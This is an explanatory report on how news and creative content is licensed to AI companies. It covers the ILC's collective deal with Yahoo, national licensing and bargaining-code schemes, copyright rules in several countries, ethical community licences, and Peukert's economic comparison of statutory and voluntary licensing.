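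Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to what Leeds, the ILC's co-founder, calls "demand-side revenue". He told Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, that the percentage rises with a licensee's revenue so that new companies can afford to enter the market. He declined to give the amount.

Publishers pay nothing to join the collective, which keeps a percentage of the money to cover its costs. They can leave from one month to the next and can still make their own deals, John Boyden of the collective told Veseling (2026, *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*). Before the launch, Leeds told the Reuters Institute that members would be able to withdraw particular content or refuse particular licences.

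The ILC divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content Scout uses for retrieval, grounding or display, and whether Scout credits the publisher. Deck (2026), writing for Nieman Lab, quotes an example from Guaglione's article in which a publisher whose work only helped to check a fact might get less than the Associated Press would for election results that Scout displayed and credited.

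### How the shares might work out

Suppose, using invented weights, that each word Scout reads only to check something earns 1 point, each word it displays earns 3, and a credit doubles the total. Someone asks Scout about a storm, and the answer draws on three publishers.

| Publisher | Use | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional paper | 100 words displayed, with credit | 100 × 3 × 2 = 600 | 50% |
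| News agency | 300 words read, no credit | 300 × 1 = 300 | 25% |
| Weather site | 100 words displayed, no credit | 100 × 3 = 300 | 25% |

In practice the collective would add up each publisher's points over a month or a quarter and divide the whole fund in proportion.

If Yahoo credited the weather site too, the site would have 600 points and the total would rise to 1,500. The weather site's share would rise to 40% and the regional paper's would fall to 40%, although Scout had used the paper's work as before. Yahoo would pay the same fee either way because the fee depends on revenue. Under a formula like this one, the credit rule affects how publishers split the fee but gives Yahoo no financial reason to credit anyone.

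The total fee matters more to small publishers than the formula does. If Yahoo paid $100,000 a month and the collective kept 10%, the remaining $90,000 would average $30 for each of 3,000 brands. To pay an average of $1,000 a month, the collective would need about $40 million a year from its licensees, and famous publishers would probably receive most of it.

Supporters expect far more. Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated on the day of the launch that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It based this on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and on how models improve with more training data. The estimate is a poor guide to this licence, because Yahoo is paying for content in its answers. It also assumes that companies like OpenAI will pay, but Yahoo, the first to sign, was unusually friendly to the collective. Yahoo is a large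 publisher itself, supported the collective before becoming its customer, and had an employee among the editors of the RSL standard.

### National schemes

Some countries already have bodies that could offer such licences. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center sells an annual licence and a separate training licence for AI systems that companies offer to outsiders, such as customer chatbots, according to its *AISTL Overview Sheet* (2026). In Britain, one collective licensing body already pays publishers more than £50 million a year, half of it from corporate licences, Digiday reports. The figure covers every kind of collective licensing, so it doesn't measure AI income. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* says payments from a planned British licence for AI training are unlikely to be transformational if they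 resemble existing ones.

Nearly every Danish news organisation, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through a publishers' collective called DPCMO. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets in search results, and ProRata is to build a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content.

OpenAI has not signed a deal with DPCMO. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish journalism but won't pay for it. Because Danish publishers have stuck together, none of them has a deal with OpenAI, while many publishers elsewhere in Europe do. DPCMO is now suing.

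The ILC's members have made no such commitment, which helps the ILC recruit publishers but weakens its threat to refuse access. An AI company could sign separate deals with the twenty publishers it most wants and ignore the rest, whose combined work it might barely need.

### Who owns the tollbooths

Brookings objects that the companies whose AI products take readers away from publishers are also building the systems publishers must use to seek payment. A newspaper that loses advertising because of AI summaries depends on the firms that caused the loss for its licence income. The companies Brookings criticises include Google and Microsoft, which both fund it.

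The objection applies most strongly to Google, which writes the summaries, runs the programme that pays for them and decides which articles contributed "significantly". Publishers have no independent count to check Google's against. Microsoft is in a similar position because it runs a marketplace, has its own AI search and sells Bing's search results to companies such as Yahoo. But its marketplace lets publishers deal with other buyers, if enough buyers join.

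Cloudflare doesn't compete with publishers for readers, but it earns money from both publishers and AI companies. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that OpenAI pays Cloudflare for hints about when pages have changed, which spare OpenAI's crawler unnecessary visits. Cloudflare might therefore hesitate to set defaults that OpenAI dislikes, although its decision to block training crawlers on pages with advertising suggests that it hasn't so far. The ILC has the fewest conflicts of interest because content owners run it, but it relies on companies like Cloudflare to block crawlers that haven't paid.

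Publishers can protect themselves partly by joining several schemes, since the ILC, for one, allows it, though this doesn't loosen Google's hold on search.

### Standard terms and the power to refuse

Standard terms leave a publisher fewer ways to forbid a use. The sample licence file on the RSL Collective site permits "ai-all", which includes training, grounding and any AI use not yet invented, under one shared licence. A publisher that copied the sample unchanged would offer all of these uses. To sell summaries but withhold training, it would have to narrow the file itself, which it can do because prohibitions override permissions in RSL. The shared licence would still have to match the narrowed file, since an AI company that accepts the licence gains access to all the content that refers to it.

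Yahoo's licence is narrower than the sample because Yahoo pays for content used in Scout's answers. But Anthropic's model writes those answers, and a Microsoft service finds many of the pages. To keep its articles out of training, a publisher would need Yahoo's contracts with both companies to forbid training on them, just as a news agency's customers have to pass on a ban on AI summaries.

The credit rule also changes what a publisher can insist on. Under the newspaper's own clause, an answer without a link is a breach, so the newspaper can sue or threaten to end the deal. Under the ILC's formula, an uncredited use earns the publisher less, but Yahoo can omit credit and still comply unless the licence separately requires it.

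Large publishers lose little from this, because they can withdraw from a licence and negotiate their own. A local paper never had the power to demand a 75-word limit, and Veseling quotes Boyden's estimate that most publishers' compensation is "effectively zero". Such a paper gains some income and keeps the right to leave. Mid-sized publishers have the most to lose. They might have won a training ban or a word limit from a smaller AI company, but that company will be reluctant to bargain once it can license content from 3,000 brands on one set of terms.

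## What public rules leave open and how far contracts fill it

A local newspaper with no chance of negotiating a training ban could still get one from a legislature, because a statute also binds companies that never signed a contract. But by December 2026, governments had mostly made rules about opt-outs and disclosure, leaving the price of content and nearly everything about how AI products use it to contracts and the courts.

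### The rules as they stand

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-out from commercial text and data mining. They must also publish a summary of their training content. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

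The Commission's template for the summary asks for the largest public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by how much content the developer took from each. For licensed material, the developer states only whether it has commercial licences and for what kinds of content, such as text or images. The template leaves out articles that a system fetches only to answer a question. A regional paper might learn that a company scraped its site heavily, but not which articles the company took or whether its system fetches the paper's articles to answer questions. Jurcys and Fenwick cite critics who expect such rules to help large rightsholders enforce their rights but do little for individual creators.

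In Britain, copying articles for commercial training generally requires permission, but the rule is weaker when copying happens abroad. In November 2025 the High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model trained overseas was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal.

The British government had wanted to let companies train on published work unless the owner opted out. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee urged it to rule out any new copyright exception for training and to strengthen licensing, transparency and enforcement. According to Brookings, the committee called long-term dependence on opaque models trained overseas a "poor bet". The government decided not to widen the exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but it hasn't required companies to disclose training data. Phelan's petition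 *Protect creators' rights* asked for such a requirement and passed 10,000 signatures. On 27 August the government replied that it would look at best practice on transparency in a review of creators' control over their work.

U.S. courts still haven't settled whether training is fair use (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the White House said that it is, but asked Congress to leave the question to the courts and to explore voluntary licensing. Two bills would instead strengthen copyright owners' position. The TRAIN Act would let them subpoena a developer's training records, and a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require consent before training. Both will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes them. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a general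 description of their training data, including whether they bought or licensed any of it.

### Bargaining codes and compulsory licences

A *bargaining code* pushes platforms to make deals with publishers by making it expensive not to. Australia passed its newest version, the News Bargaining Incentive, on 20 August 2026 (The Jakarta Post, *Australia passes law to levy tech giants*, 2026). Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn must pay 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue unless they strike deals with eight news businesses (Stan, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, 2026). A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$25 million, and no single media outlet could receive more than a quarter of that.

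Australia's levy applies whether or not a platform carries news, so a platform cannot avoid it by blocking news links. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 covered only platforms that made news available, so Meta blocked news links there, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

Australia's News Bargaining Incentive does not cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). OpenAI owes nothing under it, however many Australian articles ChatGPT summarises. Google's payment depends on its advertising revenue, so it doesn't rise when AI Overviews use more journalism. Canada has no AI rule to supplement its news law. Its 50-page AI strategy doesn't contain the word "copyright", according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026).

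A *statutory licence*, also called a compulsory licence, lets anyone use protected work without permission if they pay a rate set by a public body. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed one for AI training. Developers would have paid a share of their revenue, and owners could not have refused. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a lobby group for rightsholders, says India has not moved forward with the plan after opposition from the US government, creators and the technology sector. In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a bill that would require developers to disclose the protected works they use and pay for them. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies.

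Australia has gone back and forth on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. In October 2025 the government rejected a text and data mining exception and said it would consider statutory, collective and voluntary licences (Milicevic and Giles, *Copyright and AI*, 2025). In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train on Australian work without the artist's control (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). Two months later, Information Age reported that the government was considering allowing training on local content (*Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed*, 2026). The law firm Hamilton Locke expected draft legislation in early 2027 (*No free pass for AI*).

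### Seven things a rule might protect

| Function | What law requires | What contracts have secured | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | EU developers must honour opt-outs; Britain requires a licence for commercial copying; US courts are still deciding | Author opt-ins at HarperCollins; training bans in API terms | Work already in trained models, if its owner can't afford to sue |
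| Payment | News levies in Australia and Canada, not tied to AI use | From $5,000 a book to over $250 million for News Corp | Most small publishers and most individual writers |
| Attribution | Links in Google's AI results in Britain; authors' right to be named in many countries | Links in ChatGPT; extra money for credited work in the Yahoo licence | Answers that a model writes from training alone |
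| Accuracy | Defamation law; EU data protection law for facts about people | Control over use of the publisher's name, where negotiated | Ordinary mistakes about events |
| Harmful or military use | EU bans on a few practices, with military systems exempt | Restrictions in a few community licences | Military use of a model trained on news |
| Transparency | Summaries of training data in the EU and California | Private usage reports and some inspection rights | Whether a particular article was used, unless someone sues |
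| People in the content | EU data protection; voice and likeness laws in some US states | No actors' faces in Disney's abandoned deal; deletion duties at X | People named in stories, where the law gives them no claim |

Law and contract depend on each other when it comes to consent. HarperCollins could offer its authors a choice because the authors held the rights. The EU's opt-out also gives owners a choice, but the limits of the mining exception behind it are unsettled. The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court held that the exception didn't cover song lyrics a model had memorised.

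Contracts have produced far more money than public rules, though little of it goes to the people who wrote the material. Jia and colleagues put Reddit's data licences at $203 million by early 2024, none of which went to its users. They found few deals that share revenue with contributors, and the only public figure among those is $2,500. Under EU law, authors who license or transfer their exclusive rights are entitled to appropriate and proportionate pay, so a European journalist may have a claim to part of a publisher's AI fee.

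Publishers have done better on attribution. An author's legal right to be named covers the text of an article but not the facts in it, so an AI summary in new words may not have to name the reporter. A contract can still require a link to the article. Neither the right nor the contract helps when a model answers from what it learned in training, because its weights do not record which newspaper a fact came from.

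Accuracy is probably the largest gap. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 45% had at least one significant problem. The models tested are now old, and the study didn't compare licensed sources with unlicensed ones. But a licensing contract gives a publisher little reason to press for fewer errors in general. A publisher will object if a chatbot attributes a wrong football score to it. If the chatbot gives the same wrong score without naming a source, the reader is just as misinformed, but no publisher has reason to complain.

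The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A newspaper could refuse to sell its archive to a defence ministry. But to stop the ministry from using a general model trained on that archive, the newspaper would need the AI company to give up defence customers, and few archives are valuable enough for a company to agree to that.

People who appear in an article have some legal rights but almost no contractual ones. Suppose the *Courier*'s report on the leaking tank named the wrong plant manager, and the paper corrected it the next day. In the EU, he could ask each company to correct any copy of the error it still held, although nobody can simply edit a name in a model's weights. In most of the United States, he would have to prove defamation. A licence could require every recipient to replace a corrected article within hours, as news agencies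 already ask of their customers. This would probably help him sooner than a lawsuit, but if a database company ignored the correction, he couldn't enforce the clause because he isn't a party to the contract.

The law is stricter for photographs, because the AI Act bans the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build face recognition databases, regardless of what the site's owner has agreed to.

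### Licences that set ethical limits

Some communities license their material more to control who benefits from it than to earn a fee. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori to record set phrases and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. It turned down an approach from Lionbridge, an American company that gathered language data for technology firms.

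Te Hiku shares data under its Kaitiakitanga licence, whose name refers to guardianship. Users must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass benefits back to Māori. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that no other organisation had yet used the licence and that questions remained about whether it could be enforced. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, drafted at the University of Pretoria for African datasets, users in developing countries get easier terms and those in rich countries are expected to share benefits.

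Te Hiku has kept control of its recordings mainly by holding them on its own systems and choosing who can access them. The licence couldn't stop others from collecting Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI used 1,381 hours of internet audio labelled as Māori to train Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, and Te Hiku criticised the company for taking the language without its speakers' consent.

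Licences for AI models are a harder test of ethical limits, since many more people use the models. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had published the weights and couldn't take them back. Within days it made an exception to the ban for American national security agencies.

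### The case for contracts, and against

Contracts are quicker than legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years later. The *Times* and Amazon could agree on the use of excerpts in Alexa, a product that no copyright statute mentions, in a single deal. Contracts can also be more exact. A legislature is unlikely to cap excerpts from a book at 200 consecutive words, or to decide how many songs a Suno subscriber may download each month.

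The AIIA (2025), an Australian technology trade body, prefers voluntary licensing because it is flexible. Copyright Agency (2025) sees no market failure in licensing text and images. The AIIA represents buyers and Copyright Agency represents sellers, so their agreement is unusual and carries some weight, though neither speaks mainly for those who can't get a deal. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, adds that a government that legislates too early may displace arrangements that are "quietly working".

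Most content licensing contracts with AI companies are secret, so legislators can't read them to find out whether they are working, and publishers negotiating new contracts can't learn from them. A publisher that discovers that "display" doesn't cover audio will fix its own contract, while others go on signing the old wording.

Owners negotiate contracts primarily for income. Their interests often coincide with what readers need, as when a newspaper demands a link, but the *Times* let Amazon train AI on its work, and Reddit sells access to posts it stops others from copying. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and indigenous media are almost entirely missing from the market, according to Brookings, which thinks losing them would do the most civic harm. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents could bargain for creators too small to hire a lawyer. They acknowledge that such agents might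 collude or work at cross purposes, so they want public supervision.

The public can lose access as well. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages, to copying little more than Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been scraping the archived posts. A historian studying what Reddit users said about a hurricane loses that record, though she has no part in the dispute. Copyright law makes some exceptions for researchers and libraries, but a company negotiating a licence has no reason to consider either group.

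### What the European Parliament's study found

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, to compare a statutory licence with the alternatives. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025) estimates how much users, AI companies and creators would together gain each year under each system.

His main concern is the supply of new work, since paying for existing articles doesn't produce more of them. He cites studies of stock-photo sites in which contributions fell by about 20% after a site opened its images to AI training or admitted AI-made pictures. In his model, the value of an AI service is

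A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

Here *D* is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of them that companies may train on. μ is the supply of new works divided by the amount needed to keep the stock up to date, capped at 1. The exponent γ sets how much missing material matters, and *m* sets how much outdated material matters. As an invented example, if owners withdraw 10% of all works and γ is 2, the service loses 19% of its value, because 0.9² is 0.81. If new works reach only 80% of the required amount and *m* is 0.5, it loses about another 11%.

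AI companies pass some of their royalty costs on to users. Under the statutory licence, companies may train on everything, and a regulator sets the royalty just high enough to keep μ at 1. In the voluntary market, companies need each owner's agreement, and the two sides have equal bargaining power.

| Billions of dollars a year | Statutory licence | Voluntary licences |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 96.7 | 54.9 |
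| AI companies | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Creators, after the cost of new work | 0.003 | 32.2 |
| Administration | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Total | 98.8 | 84.6 |

A free exception for training would yield $79.8 billion. An exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's current rule, would yield $73.9 billion, because some owners would withdraw their work and nobody would pay for new work.

The result depends heavily on what "voluntary" means in the model. Creators and AI companies split the companies' sales, so the study's figures imply royalty rates. Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion and companies keep $2.3 billion, a royalty of about 49%, which is high for a rate the study calls modest. In the voluntary market, creators would receive about 96% of sales, whereas Mather Economics' optimistic estimate for collective licensing was no more than 35%.

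The $14.2 billion advantage is therefore mostly an advantage over voluntary licences so expensive that they push up the price of the service until many users give it up. Today's market has a different problem, which is that a few large publishers receive moderate fees and everyone else receives nothing. Peukert's other objection to voluntary licensing fits this market better, because it holds that finding and paying millions of owners costs so much that companies deal only with large ones, which makes their training data less representative. He cites research in which clearing the rights in old works cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising them.

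Peukert says his numbers illustrate the model and are not policy advice. Nobody has good data on how fast training material becomes outdated or how much extra work a royalty would produce. If a licensing body's costs were high, or AI companies faced little competition, the best royalty in the model could fall close to zero. He also finds that setting the rate slightly too high does little damage, while setting it slightly too low quickly reduces the supply of new work, so a regulator should err on the high side. The model counts a dollar as equally valuable to a user and a photographer, and it gives no value to attribution or to the freedom to refuse.

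### Objections to a compulsory licence

An American appeals court refused in 2001 to impose a compulsory licence on the file-sharing service Napster. It objected that an infringer could escape penalties by paying royalties, and that owners would lose the power to refuse permission or negotiate terms. Peukert replies to the first objection that a compulsory licence for AI training could cover only future works, so it would not affect lawsuits over past copying. He replies to the second that each owner who withdraws makes the training data less representative and ignores the harm to everyone else.

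That reply is reasonable for a stock photograph but much weaker for Te Hiku's recordings, because the community wants to decide who builds tools for its language and a royalty doesn't replace that decision. The Lords committee wants owners to keep the right to refuse, while Peukert, in the Parliament's study, wants to take it away. Both see a market that works badly, and Brookings describes their findings as strikingly convergent.

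A statutory licence would also prevent publishers from attaching conditions. Peukert's version provides payment for training, but no word limit, duty to correct errors or ban on later uses unless the legislature adds one. Publishers could still sell access for grounding on their own terms, which might suit newspapers better than book authors, whose older work is worth more for training than for answering current questions.

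The Digital Creators Coalition argues that Australia's proposals would breach the country's trade agreement with the United States and several copyright treaties. Treaties do allow some compulsory licences, and the United States has had one for recording songs since 1909, but nobody has tested one for AI training. The coalition also warns that creators would receive a tiny fraction of their work's value. In Peukert's model, creators do recover their costs and earn almost nothing more, which he defends as the intended result.

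Brookings favours a statutory scheme that publishers could leave to make their own deals. Peukert ranks opt-outs low, but that doesn't settle whether this scheme would work, because his opt-out system pays nothing and so gives owners no reason to stay in. With a royalty, a local paper might stay while the *Times* left. The scheme would then cover fewer works, and would probably lose the most valuable ones.

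Two options reported in Australia would protect developers from copyright claims, one if they paid into a fund and the other if they reached a set number of deals with rightsholders, according to an open letter that the News Media Alliance (2026) signed with other groups. A developer could meet the deal quota by signing with whichever owners charged least. The remaining owners would lose the right to sue and get no fee, unless the law gave them a share.
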